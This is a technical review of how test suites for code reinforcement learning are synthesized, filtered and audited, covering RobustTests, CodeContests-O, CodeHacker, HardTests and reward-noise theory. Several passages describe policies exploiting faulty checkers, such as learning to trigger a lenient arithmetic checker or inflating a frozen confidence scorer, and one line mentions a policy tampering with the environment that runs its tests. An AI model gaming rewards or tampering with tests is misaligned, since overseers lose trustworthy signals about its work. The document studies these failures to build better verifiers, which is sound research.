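*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents RobustTests, a pipeline that adds to the CodeContests+ suites. The model Kimi-K2 first writes programs for each problem with subtle mistakes that should show up only on some inputs. The pipeline runs them on the existing tests and keeps only near-correct programs, which pass some tests and fail others. If several programs pass and fail exactly the same tests, it keeps one.

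Kimi-K2 then receives these faulty programs and writes tests to make them fail. The pipeline replaces the outputs Kimi-K2 predicted with those of a reference solution, uses a validator to remove invalid inputs, and drops any test that all the faulty programs pass.

Many of the remaining tests catch the same bugs. To find duplicates, the pipeline gives each test a failure vector, a list that records which faulty programs fail it. With three faulty programs, a test that only the first and second fail has the vector (1, 1, 0), and a test that only the third fails has the vector (0, 0, 1). If two tests have the first vector and one has the second, a suite with room for two tests should include one of each kind. RobustTests groups similar vectors with K-means, a standard clustering method, then takes tests from each group in turn until it has about 40.

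RobustTests discards any program that passes all the existing tests, because it cannot determine whether that program is correct. This also removes the faulty programs that the existing tests miss, which are the ones a better suite should catch. The new tests therefore target bugs that the existing suite already detects at least once. They can still help if they catch related bugs that the existing tests miss, or if they make a small suite more varied.

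Zhang and colleagues work through one problem in detail. The task is to find the edge lengths of a tree, given its shape and the sum of each vertex's distances to all the others. The problem statement guarantees that the lengths are positive whole numbers. The pipeline combined 177 old tests with 75 new ones aimed at 12 faulty programs. The validator removed two tests, and all the faulty programs passed two others. The pipeline chose 40 of the remaining 248.

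One of the new tests has eight vertices in a line, with the distance sums 32, 28, 22, 16, 16, 22, 28 and 32. Moving from the first vertex to the second brings seven vertices closer and puts one farther away, so the sum must fall by six times the length of the first edge. It falls by 4, so the edge would have to be two thirds long. No whole-number edge lengths fit this input, so it is invalid. The validator confirmed that the graph was a tree and that the sums were in range, but it did not check whether suitable lengths existed. The expected output gives the first edge a length of 0, which the problem does not allow, and the test rejected correct programs by Qwen3-32B.

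Zhang and colleagues use this case to show the limits of their validator. They also print a six-vertex test as a representative example of the new tests, and it has the same fault, which they do not mention. Its first two sums are 15 and 12, which would give the first edge a length of 3/4. The validator could have caught both faulty tests by computing the lengths, recalculating the sums from them and comparing those sums with the input.

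In a wider check, validators rejected about 30% of the raw tests, and about 10% of those they accepted were still invalid. The selection process may favour invalid tests. When an input has no right answer, different programs are likely to print different outputs, so a faulty program will often disagree with the reference solution, and the pipeline will count the test as one that catches a bug. Zhang and colleagues use a graded reward to limit the damage from the invalid tests that remain.

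### Learning from contest submissions

*CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) improves the CodeContests+ test generators using programs that people submitted to contests, on average 309 correct and 594 wrong ones per problem. The pipeline runs the tests on these programs and gives GPT-5 a report listing the correct programs that failed, the wrong programs that passed and any error messages. GPT-5 then edits parts of the generator, removes unhelpful commands and adds new ones. This repeats until the suite accepts at least 95% of the correct programs and rejects at least 90% of the wrong ones, or for at most three rounds. The same loop also improves the checkers. The pipeline produced suites for 11,682 problems, averaging 40 tests each.

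This feedback can reveal mistakes that a model would not have thought of, but the loop depends on the contest's verdicts being right. Wang and colleagues found a Codeforces submission that passed all the official tests but printed 2 for one of their inputs when the correct answer was 3. CodeContests-O prompts GPT-5 to replace commands whose inputs make supposedly correct programs fail. In a case like this one, GPT-5 could delete a good test because it was stricter than the official ones.

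Human mistakes are also an imperfect guide to a policy's mistakes. In a comparison by He and colleagues, 30.0% of the wrong programs written by three language models exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of those written by people. A suite tuned on human submissions may therefore put too little weight on catching slow programs. The refinement also finishes before training, so it cannot account for the policy's own mistakes.

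*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) works on the incorrect programs that RobustTests has to discard. It compared official verdicts with those of the CodeContests+ tests and found about 6,000 submissions where the two disagreed. The pipeline targets programs that passed the CodeContests+ tests but failed the official ones. The official verdict gives good reason to believe that such a program has a bug the CodeContests+ tests missed.

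CodeHacker is named after the "hacks" on Codeforces, in which contestants try to break each other's programs. A model reads the faulty program for possible weaknesses and tests them by running the program on small inputs. To check whether the program handles disconnected graphs, for example, the model might try a graph with two unconnected points. It can also write short calculations to check whether a number would become too large for the program to store. Once it finds a weakness, the model writes a generator for an input that exploits it, and a standard solution supplies the expected output.

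One of its methods targets programs that compare texts by hashing, which means converting each text to a number and comparing the numbers. Such a program gives a wrong answer when two different texts have the same number. With a billion possible numbers, a random search typically finds two such texts after trying about 40,000, so a random test with only a few texts would almost never include such a pair.

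Before it attacks any submissions, CodeHacker tests its own validator and checker. The model writes invalid inputs that the validator should reject and unusual valid inputs that it should accept, then repairs the validator if it misjudges any of them. It tests the checker in a similar way, with wrong outputs that look right and correct outputs that look unusual. This partly closes the gap that Wang and colleagues left open, because invalid inputs can expose a validator that is too lenient. However, the model has to notice a constraint to write inputs that deliberately violate it, and a model that overlooked the constraint once may overlook it again. Human experts had to write or repair validators or checkers in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for hard problems.

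### Where trusted solutions run out

All six pipelines need problems that already have trusted solutions. About a third of the 47,136 problems that He and colleagues collected had none. Wang and colleagues estimate that more than 100,000 programming problems have both a public statement and a public solution. rStar-Coder ended up with nearly four times as many machine-written problems, and a model can write more.

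The range of usable problems is also narrow. Cai and colleagues exclude problems that involve images, ask for a single function, or require the program to exchange messages with a judge while it runs. This leaves self-contained contest tasks in which a program reads an input and prints an answer. Zhang and colleagues list the need for solutions as a limitation of their method, since much real programming work has no finished solution to run.

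He and colleagues tried to get around this by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a deliberately slow solution that tries every possibility, which is often easier to get right than an efficient one. In one problem about a card game with wildcards, the model could not find a correct efficient solution, but its slow one gave the right answers for rows of up to ten cards. The slow solution computes the expected outputs for ten small inputs chosen as edge cases. An eleventh input is as large as the problem allows and has no expected output, so a program passes that test if it finishes in time.

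This removes the need for a human solution but brings back the risk that a model misreads the problem and puts its mistake into the expected outputs. The large input tests only speed, so a program that is correct on small numbers but wrong on large ones, because a total becomes too big to store, could pass all eleven tests.

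## What can be shown by reasoning about a fixed test suite

Some properties of a fixed test suite follow from how training uses it, so a developer can work them out before running anything. The rates in the worked examples below are illustrative, not measured.

### Why freezing prevents co-adaptation

The argument has four steps:

1. Co-adaptation requires the tests to change in the policy's favour during training.
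2. Training can make the tests favour the policy only by updating the writer's weights or by letting it write new tests in response to the policy's programs.
3. A frozen writer receives no updates, and it finishes the fixed suite before the first training step.
4. The suite therefore can't become more lenient during the run, whatever programs the policy writes.

A fixed model may still write useless tests, but the policy's success on them doesn't train the model to write more.

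The third step has to hold for the whole project as well as for a single run. Suppose a developer trains a policy on each of five candidate suites and keeps the suite that gave the highest training reward. This choice favours lenient suites much as updating the writer's weights would, even though those weights never changed. The developer can avoid the problem by comparing the policies on trusted tests instead.

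The policy can also influence the suite before training. For example, Gorinski and colleagues dropped every problem that their starting model could not solve. This influence occurs only once, so its effect can't build up.

### What freezing leaves open

The argument applies only to the test writer. The policy still moves toward whatever the suite accepts. For example, the weak suite for the earlier counting problem accepted both the correct program with ≤ and the faulty one with <. If a group of 16 has four correct programs, four faulty ones and eight that crash, GRPO gives the eight passing programs an advantage of +1 and the eight that crash −1. The update makes the faulty program more common, even though the tests have not changed.

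If a fixed test suite passes both a correct program and a wrong one, it will never distinguish them, though a co-trained test writer might eventually find a test that does. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that a fixed suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error doesn't average out over the training run.

A frozen scorer can be easier to exploit than one that keeps changing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, describes an experiment that rewarded a model for confidence in its own answers. The policy learned to exploit a frozen scorer by about step 100, while a scorer that changed with the policy held up for 150 steps. Other researchers found that the changing scorer also failed in longer runs. Confidence is probably much easier to inflate than test results, so these findings are weak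 evidence about unit tests.

Freezing the test writer also can't remove blind spots that it shared with the policy from the start. Both may have learned from the same web pages and code, including the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Two related Llama models matched 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no direct link between them.

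Agreement was higher between models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size, which supports choosing a test writer from another family. Agreement was also higher between more accurate models, so although a stronger test writer makes fewer mistakes, a strong policy may be more likely to share them.

Nor does freezing stop a policy from tampering with the environment that runs the tests.

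### The gap in expected reward

How strongly a suite favours correct programs depends on two rates. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a correct program earns 1 with probability TPR, so its expected reward is TPR. A wrong program earns 1 only if the suite fails to reject it, so its expected reward is the false-positive rate, 1 − TNR. The gap is

J = TPR − (1 − TNR) = TPR + TNR − 1

Statisticians know J as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect suite, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong programs equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong programs more often than right ones. A suite with a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.12 has a J of 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78.

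Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the same relation as one formula, in which the expected reward is the false-positive rate plus J times the true reward. GRPO removes the constant false-positive rate when it subtracts the group's mean, so in a large group a correct program's average advantage is J/σ higher than a wrong program's.

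At any single step, this is arithmetic, provided that the rates describe the programs the policy is currently writing. Using J to predict a whole run also assumes that the rates stay constant and that every wrong program has the same chance of being accepted. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real checkers can violate such assumptions. A fixed suite violates the second of these assumptions because it either always or never accepts a particular wrong program, apart from cases involving borderline time limits or random behaviour.

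J also has to be positive on each problem, because GRPO compares programs only within a problem. J was negative for the earlier problem about the second-largest distinct value, where the suite rejected every correct program and accepted one kind of faulty program. If J is 0.9 on nine tenths of the problems and −0.5 on the rest, the average is 0.76, but training still favors faulty programs over correct ones on a tenth of the problems.

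### How many rewarded programs are correct

A positive J doesn't mean that most rewarded programs are correct. If a share c of the policy's programs is correct, the precision is

c × TPR / (c × TPR + (1 − c) × false-positive rate)

With a TPR of 0.90, this gives:

| Correct programs in the sample | False-positive rate | Correct and rewarded | Wrong and rewarded | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
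| 20% | 0.12 | 18% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 60% | 0.12 | 54% | 4.8% | 92% |
| 60% | 0.50 | 54% | 20% | 73% |

The second row is the optimistic case, in which the policy improves and the suite still catches 88% of the wrong programs. The reward then becomes more reliable without any change to the tests, because fewer programs are wrong. But training removes the kinds of wrong program that the suite catches and leaves those it misses, so the false-positive rate among the remaining wrong programs should rise. At a false-positive rate of 0.50, precision is only 73%, and J has fallen from 0.78 to 0.40.

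In a simple model of training, each update multiplies the probability of every accepted program on a problem by the same factor, so the ratio of correct to wrong programs among those accepted never changes. Precision stays at 65%, and training ends with a policy whose programs all pass the tests and are correct 65% of the time. Real policies can do better because what they learn from one problem can help them on another.

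Some evidence suggests that the rates shift. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which a model that judged answers without a reference caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. That judge was not a test suite, and the measurement did not involve reinforcement learning.

In Zhang's training runs with real unit tests, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed flat over 400 steps for two small models and fell slightly for a third. It also did not grow in 800-step runs with two of the models. Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. These results fit the simple model but are only a weak test of it, because the first model improved by less than three percentage points on new problems and its precision had little room to change.

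### When errors are random

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used J to work out how the share of wrong programs, p, should change during GRPO training. In their simplest case, with a learning rate η, the rate of change is

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

All the factors except J are positive, so the share of wrong programs shrinks toward zero if J is positive, stays where it is if J is zero, and grows toward one if J is negative. They estimate that training on noisy rewards with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with perfect rewards, but ends in the same place.

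They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 steps while randomly flipping the verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
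| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the theory, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up. False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. Dividing by σ may explain part of this. If 12.8% of the programs are correct, σ is about 0.19 in the run with only false negatives and 0.44 in the run with only false positives, so the same J produces a larger difference in advantage in the first run. The effect is smaller with eight programs per group, because many groups in the first run contain no rewarded program.

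Random errors can also change where training ends. Developers often add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting model. Training then settles where the reward's pull balances the penalty, and a smaller J weakens that pull. Rad and colleagues derive this from their equations, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also concludes that randomly flipped rewards lead to a worse endpoint.

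### When the policy can learn to trigger the errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies checker errors that depend on the answer. The researchers trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker with planted faults. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. When the checker also accepted answers close to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the reward, leaving little to learn from, and true accuracy stalled below the level reached with the perfect checker.

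The checker's initial false-positive rate did not predict how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted wrong answers by allowing errors in only one direction. This lowered the initial rate but led to worse results, probably because the checker now rewarded a consistent bias. False negatives mostly just delayed learning. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved.

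These were planted errors in arithmetic, so the size of the effects may not carry over to code. Still, a checker that accepts near misses is a good analogy for a suite that accepts near-correct programs. The prediction that a positive J leads to full accuracy failed here. J was positive at the start but fell toward zero as the checker came to accept nearly everything.

Knowing the error rates doesn't solve this problem. Cai and colleagues correct the reward by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by J. With the earlier rates, an accepted program gets about 1.13 and a rejected one about −0.15, and the corrected reward averages exactly 1 for correct programs and 0 for wrong ones. But every accepted program gets the same 1.13, so the correction can't separate a correct program from a wrong one that always passes. Gupta and Joshi report that no one has yet extended the theory of random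 errors to errors that a policy can learn to exploit under GRPO.

### What one wrong expected output does

Under an all-or-nothing reward, one wrong expected output makes every correct program fail. If each test independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a suite of n tests is free of errors with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is about 85% for 16 tests, which is roughly the average suite size in AceCode-87K, and about 37% for 100 tests.

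When a test expects a wrong answer, the effect on training depends on whether any program gives that answer. If none does, all the programs get 0 and the problem contributes nothing to training. If one faulty program in a group of 16 is the only one to pass the whole suite, GRPO strongly reinforces the bug because it gives rare successes a large advantage. The faulty program gets an advantage of about +3.9, and every correct program gets about −0.26.

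Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a writer that misreads a problem will probably get several of its tests wrong. If all the bad tests belong to 5% of the problems, and 20% of the tests for those problems are wrong, the overall error rate is still 1%. But 95% of the suites have no bad tests, however many tests they contain. The 37% figure is therefore pessimistic if errors cluster.

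A pass-rate reward is much less fragile. If every program fails the bad test, they all lose the same amount and their advantages don't change. Under the graded reward that Zhang and colleagues use with RobustTests, a program gets 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of its pass rate. A correct program that fails one bad test out of 40 therefore gets only 0.0975. But if no program in the group passes everything, GRPO's division by σ magnifies the small differences between their rewards.

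Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a pass-rate reward and flipped 10% of the test results. Flipping each result independently lowered the final validation score from 0.884 to 0.852. Flipping a test's result for the whole group, which is closer to the effect of a wrong expected output, gave 0.881. Each score with flips comes from only two runs. Plesner and colleagues also chose new flips every time a problem came up, while a bad test in a fixed suite stays wrong for the whole run.

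The two kinds of reward also respond differently to extra tests. Wang and colleagues, who trained one model to write both programs and tests, analysed what happens when the reward counts passed tests. Let u be the share of tests that are correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong one. With enough independent tests, a correct program almost always scores higher than a wrong one if and only if

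u(1 − a) − (1 − u)b > 0

For u = 0.99, a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, the left side is about 0.2, so adding tests helps. With the same values but an all-or-nothing reward, the average J rises to 0.83 at 14 tests and then falls to 0.37 at 100, because each extra test is another chance to spoil the suite. If a wrong program passes every correct test, a is 1 and the left side can't be positive, so no number of similar tests would expose the program.

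### What agreement filtering removes

Agreement filtering reduces the number of wrong expected outputs, but how well it works depends on whether the writer and the checking program make the same mistakes. Suppose each gives the wrong answer on 10% of the tests. In the first case below, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong, their answers match half the time. In the second, both are wrong on 5% of the tests, and their wrong answers match 80% of the time.

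| Share of all tests | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right, kept | 81% | 85% |
| Only the writer wrong, deleted | 9% | 5% |
| Only the checker wrong, deleted | 9% | 5% |
| Both wrong with different answers, deleted | 0.5% | 1% |
| Both wrong with the same answer, kept | 0.5% | 4% |
| Bad tests among those kept | 0.6% | 4.5% |

The filter removes nearly all the bad tests in the first case but cuts their share by only about half in the second. If the remaining bad tests were spread randomly over suites of 16 tests, about 91% of the suites would contain none in the first case and 48% in the second.

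*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a match rate above four in five on multiple-choice questions, where models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Multiple choice makes matches more likely because there are few wrong options. Two wrong programs that each print a long list of numbers would match less often unless they had misread the problem in the same way. But two wrong answers always match when the output can only be "Yes" or "No".

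The filter only checks whether two answers differ, so it also deletes valid tests that the checking program gets wrong, such as the earlier one with [5, 5, 3]. In the first case, when only one of the two models is wrong, it deletes as many good tests as bad ones.

Filtering tests with a checking program deletes a larger share of the hard valid tests than of the ordinary ones, because the program is more likely to fail the hard ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 valid tests are ordinary and 10 are hard, and that the program has a 5% chance of failing each ordinary test and a 55% chance of failing each hard one. Its overall error rate on these tests is 10%. On average, 85.5 ordinary tests and 4.5 hard ones survive, so the hard tests' share of the suite falls from 10% to 5%.

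Filtering therefore tends to raise the TPR, because fewer correct programs fail due to a wrong expected output, and to lower the TNR, because fewer hard tests remain to catch bugs. Zeng and colleagues trained their policies with an all-or-nothing reward, which makes removing bad tests especially valuable. Losing hard tests does more harm as the policy improves, because its remaining mistakes are more likely to be ones that only the deleted tests would have caught.

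## Audits of fixed suites against programs known to be right or wrong

Researchers measure how many errors a test suite makes by running it on programs already known to be right or wrong and counting the disagreements. The known verdicts usually come from online judges, which mark submissions on contest sites. As *AutoCode* (2025) describes, a judge runs each program on the contest's own tests and accepts it only if every output is right and the program stays within the time and memory limits. Researchers count accepted programs as correct and all others as wrong.

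### Precision, recall and the two rates

Some audits report TPR and TNR, while others report precision and recall. Recall is another name for TPR. Precision also depends on the share c of the judged programs that were correct to begin with. Rearranging the earlier formula, with precision P and recall R, gives

1 − TNR = R × (1 − P)/P × c/(1 − c)

A suite's precision depends partly on how many of the programs it judged were correct, so precision is a poor basis for comparing suites that judged different programs. For example, a suite with a precision of 56% and a recall of 95% rejected 81% of the wrong programs if 20% of all the programs were correct, but 98.5% if only 2% were. Precision is still a better guide than the rejection rate to how far a developer can trust the reward for one particular model.

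### From 62% to 4%

DeepMind built the CodeContests dataset for AlphaCode, its code-writing system. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reports that the dataset's false-positive rate fell from 62% to 4% after the researchers added tests and filtered the problems. This rate is the share of accepted programs that were wrong (1 − precision), not the share of wrong programs that were accepted (1 − TNR).

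The researchers sampled up to a million programs per problem from a billion-parameter model. They picked 50 problems that the model had solved according to the tests, and read one accepted program for each. With about 12 tests per problem, collected from the web, 62% of the accepted programs were wrong. The researchers then made new tests by altering existing inputs, and kept an altered input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output. They also dropped problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all expected the same output. With about 204 tests per problem, 4% of the accepted programs were wrong.

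The 4% is two programs out of a sample of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The tests were much worse at catching slow programs. If programs that were correct but too slow for the contest are also counted as bad, the share of bad programs among those accepted fell only from 88% to 46%.

The 4% applies to the validation problems, which had an average of 190 generated tests each. The training problems had an average of 79, and the researchers did not apply the final filter to them. A policy that trains on CodeContests therefore gets its reward from weaker suites than the validation suites.

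### What later audits found in CodeContests

Wang and colleagues audited both the original CodeContests tests and their own CodeContests+ suites. They took up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect human submissions per problem and kept the 10,166 problems with at least ten of each. The audit covered 1.72 million submissions and required more than 300 million program runs, spread over 25,000 processor cores.

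For over 4,000 of the problems, the original tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions and at least 90% of the wrong ones. Such a suite has a high TNR but is useless as an all-or-nothing reward, because almost every program gets 0. Wang and colleagues blame invalid inputs and the lack of checkers for problems with several right answers. AlphaCode's researchers had looked only at accepted programs, so they could not have found this fault.

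Wang and colleagues then counted the problems on which both rates were at least 90%. The smallest version of CodeContests+, with about 25 tests per problem, had over 80% more such problems than the original, and the largest version had almost twice as many. They publish both rates for every problem, so a developer can find and drop the problems with bad suites, which an average over the dataset would hide.

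The figure of 4,000 problems is hard to reconcile with other results. If that many suites accept at most a tenth of the correct programs, the average TPR over the 10,166 problems is at most 65%. Cai and colleagues, who built CodeContests-O, measured 85% for the same dataset. Differences in how the two groups compared outputs and selected submissions may explain part of the gap. AlphaCode's researchers had also required 30 correct solutions to agree on every altered input, which should have prevented most rejections of correct programs.

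### HardTests by difficulty and by author

He et al. audited HardTests, the dataset they made with HardTestGen, on programs written by models and by people. Three models each wrote ten programs per problem for 1,253 problems, 600 from Codeforces and 653 from AtCoder. The researchers submitted the Codeforces programs to the site for a verdict and ran the AtCoder programs on official tests that had become available. For human code, they used ten submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems. The table gives precision, then recall, and level 1 means beginners' problems.

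| Programs written by | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 95%, 98% | 95%, 98% | 71%, 75% | 56%, 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 93%, 99% | 91%, 98% | 82%, 90% | 60%, 94% |
| GPT-4o | 99%, 99% | 97%, 98% | 94%, 93% | 82%, 96% |
| People | 93%, 94% | 85%, 95% | 74%, 94% | 64%, 89% |

Precision falls as the problems get harder. It would fall somewhat even if the suites were equally good at every level, because fewer programs are correct on hard problems. The same effect makes it difficult to interpret the high precision for GPT-4o, which also wrote the tests. GPT-4o writes more correct programs than the small Qwen models, which raises its precision and could hide a tendency of its tests to miss its own mistakes.

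The 56% probably comes from very few programs. He and colleagues report the recall of five suites on the 7-billion-parameter model's programs for the hardest problems, and all five figures are multiples of 5%. That would fit a group with only 20 correct programs, with HardTests accepting 19 of them and also 15 wrong programs.

He and colleagues also measured what each kind of input contributes. With only the small inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, precision for the 7-billion-parameter model was 44% at level 2 and 8% at level 4 and above. Adding random and stratified inputs raised these figures to 53% and 48%, and adding the hacking inputs raised them to 95% and 56%. KodCode and AceCode-87K also use directly written inputs, although in this study human-written programs supplied the expected outputs. The low precision suggests that such inputs are a poor basis for rewarding contest code, but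 it is weaker evidence about the simpler questions in those datasets.

The comparison with TACO, an older dataset whose test inputs a language model wrote directly, depends on who wrote the programs being judged. Averaged over the four levels, HardTests had a precision of 79% on the 7-billion-parameter model's programs, compared with 61% for TACO. On human programs, TACO's precision was slightly higher (81% against 79%), but its recall was much lower (81% against 93%). If both suites judged the same human programs, these figures imply that HardTests accepted more of the wrong ones at every level. He and colleagues point out that weaker programmers write more programs that are correct but slow, which HardTests' large inputs catch.

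### Two comparisons from 2026

Cai and colleagues ran several suites on about 11 million human-written solutions, after removing those labeled correct that failed the public tests. The last column adds J, which is TPR + TNR − 1.

| Suite | TPR | TNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% | 0.67 |
| CodeContests+, each command run once | 85.7% | 86.0% | 0.72 |
| CodeContests+, three times | 85.1% | 88.8% | 0.74 |
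| CodeContests+, five times | 83.8% | 89.4% | 0.73 |
| HardTests | 68.1% | 89.2% | 0.57 |
| CodeContests-O before feedback | 86.0% | 89.4% | 0.75 |
| CodeContests-O after three rounds | 89.4% | 90.9% | 0.80 |

Running the CodeContests+ commands more times catches more wrong programs but also rejects more correct ones. When the number of runs rises from three to five, the loss from rejecting correct programs outweighs the gain from catching wrong ones. One would expect this trade-off when a single bad test can fail a correct program.

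The last row is not a fair test of CodeContests-O because GPT-5 refined those suites using reports on how they classified this same pool of solutions. The row before feedback is a better comparison, and there CodeContests-O matches the TNR of the largest CodeContests+ version with fewer than half as many tests and has a TPR about two points higher. A fair measure of the later rounds would need solutions that were not included in the feedback.

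Shi and colleagues compared suites on 2,000 problems from CodeContests+, using only C++ submissions and the same compiler settings as Codeforces. Half the problems have one right answer for each input, and the other half need a checker. Before measuring, they used their repaired validators to remove invalid inputs from every suite, and they used their repaired checkers throughout.

| Suite | Valid inputs before removal | TPR, TNR (one right answer) | TPR, TNR (checker needed) |
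|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.4% | 99.0%, 76.3% | 84.7%, 77.7% |
| HardTests | 97.3% | 98.3%, 79.3% | 86.6%, 75.4% |
| TACO | 81.8% | 96.5%, 83.7% | 82.7%, 85.5% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7% | 96.0%, 85.7% | 96.6%, 84.0% |
| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's tests | 100% | 95.9%, 96.3% | 96.4%, 96.1% |

The gain in the last row partly follows from how the tests were made. CodeHacker writes tests to break wrong submissions that passed the CodeContests+ tests, and the audit then counts how many wrong submissions still pass. The figures show that the method can close known gaps, but not how well the new tests would catch bugs they weren't written to target.

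Cai and colleagues found that HardTests rejected nearly a third of the correct programs. After Shi and colleagues dealt with invalid inputs and missing checkers, it accepted 98% of the correct programs on problems with one right answer. Cai and colleagues suggest that HardTests concentrates too much on edge cases, but a valid edge case with the right expected output can make a correct program fail only if the program is too slow. Invalid inputs, missing checkers or differences in the test environment are more likely causes of the rejections.

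Their experiments also show that invalid inputs can make a suite look better than it is. On the problems that need a checker, removing the invalid inputs from CodeContests+ lowered its TNR from 82.2% to 82.1%, because a few wrong programs had failed only on those inputs. Repairing the checkers then raised the TNR to 84.0%, and the new tests raised it to 96.1%. Removing the invalid inputs had a tiny effect because nearly all the inputs were valid. The effect could be larger for TACO, where almost a fifth were invalid.

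### When the judge is wrong

AlphaCode's researchers read the accepted programs themselves, but the other audits so far assume the judge's verdict is correct. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checked that assumption on 20,375 submissions that AtCoder had accepted across 106 problems. A coding agent received each problem and one human solution, and wrote up to 50 test inputs without seeing the official tests or the submissions. The expected outputs came from eight accepted solutions, and further solutions settled disagreements. An input counted against a submission only if a validator approved it.

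One agent, using GPT-5.4, found bugs in 589 accepted submissions, or 2.9% of the sample. Five agents together found bugs in 906, or 4.4%. Human reviewers examined 203 of these findings and overturned none. The true number is probably higher, since the count excludes slow programs and bugs that no agent found. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) also reports accepted submissions to the USA Computing Olympiad that fail on new inputs, including one that is far too slow.

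If 4.4% of the programs labelled correct are wrong, a perfect suite would have a measured TPR of only 95.6%. The error rate on Codeforces may differ from AtCoder's, but small differences between suites with measured TPRs above 95% mean little. A lower TPR may even be a good sign, if the suite is rejecting mislabelled programs. Shi and colleagues make this argument about their own results, and experts who checked 600 of their new tests found all of them valid, but those tests lowered the TPR by only about 0.2 points.

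An auditor can't assume the tests are right either. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) notes that when generated tests reject many programs labelled correct, either the tests are wrong or the programs share a bug. Xie and colleagues had to clear 1,094 accepted submissions because their validator found that every input that broke them was invalid. Another 906 had real bugs, so without the validator most of the reported bugs would have been false.

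The researchers also ran the five agents' suites on 26,682 submissions that AtCoder had rejected for reasons other than slowness. Each suite caught between 91.9% and 93.2% of them. The official tests caught 93.6% when the researchers reran them under the same conditions, and the same number of random inputs caught about 11 percentage points less. So a model that writes its tests in advance can catch ordinary bugs in human code nearly as well as experts can, if a human solution supplies the answers.

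### Suites without human answers

Online judges have no verdicts for machine-written questions, so nobody can audit most of AceCode-87K or KodCode in this way. Xu and colleagues instead ran KodCode's procedure on questions that already had human-written tests, taken from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. GPT-4o wrote a program and tests for each question, and the researchers then ran the human-written tests on the programs that passed the filter.

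| Source | Questions | Left after the filter | Programs that passed the human tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 90 | 80 | 78 |
| LiveCodeBench | 381 | 190 | 189 |

The MBPP figure includes some programs that Xu and colleagues judged correct by hand, because they had failed only over input formats or rounding.

This checks whether the surviving programs are correct, but it doesn't measure how often the tests reject faulty ones. A correct program with a suite as weak as the earlier one for the counting problem would also count as a success. The TNR could have been measured by using the human tests to find wrong programs for the same questions, then running GPT-4o's tests on them.

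The LiveCodeBench result also covers only half of the questions. The filter dropped the other 191, which were probably harder on average, so the near-perfect score applies to the questions GPT-4o could handle.

In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) ran model-written tests on wrong programs as well as correct ones. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and a 378-problem version of MBPP, both with many extra trusted tests. For each problem, they selected five programs, mostly written by GPT-4o, with pass rates on the trusted tests ranging from very low to 100%. A model then wrote ten tests, including the expected outputs, and the researchers checked whether the correct program scored highest on them. Picking a program at random would find the correct one 20% of the time.

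| Test writer | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 79.1% | 68.5% |
| o3-mini | 88.2% | 79.9% |

An earlier version of GPT-4o wrote KodCode's tests, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B checked the tests in AceCode-87K. Writing more tests helped some models. With enough tests, DeepSeek-R1 picked out the correct program on 91.6% of the HumanEval problems.

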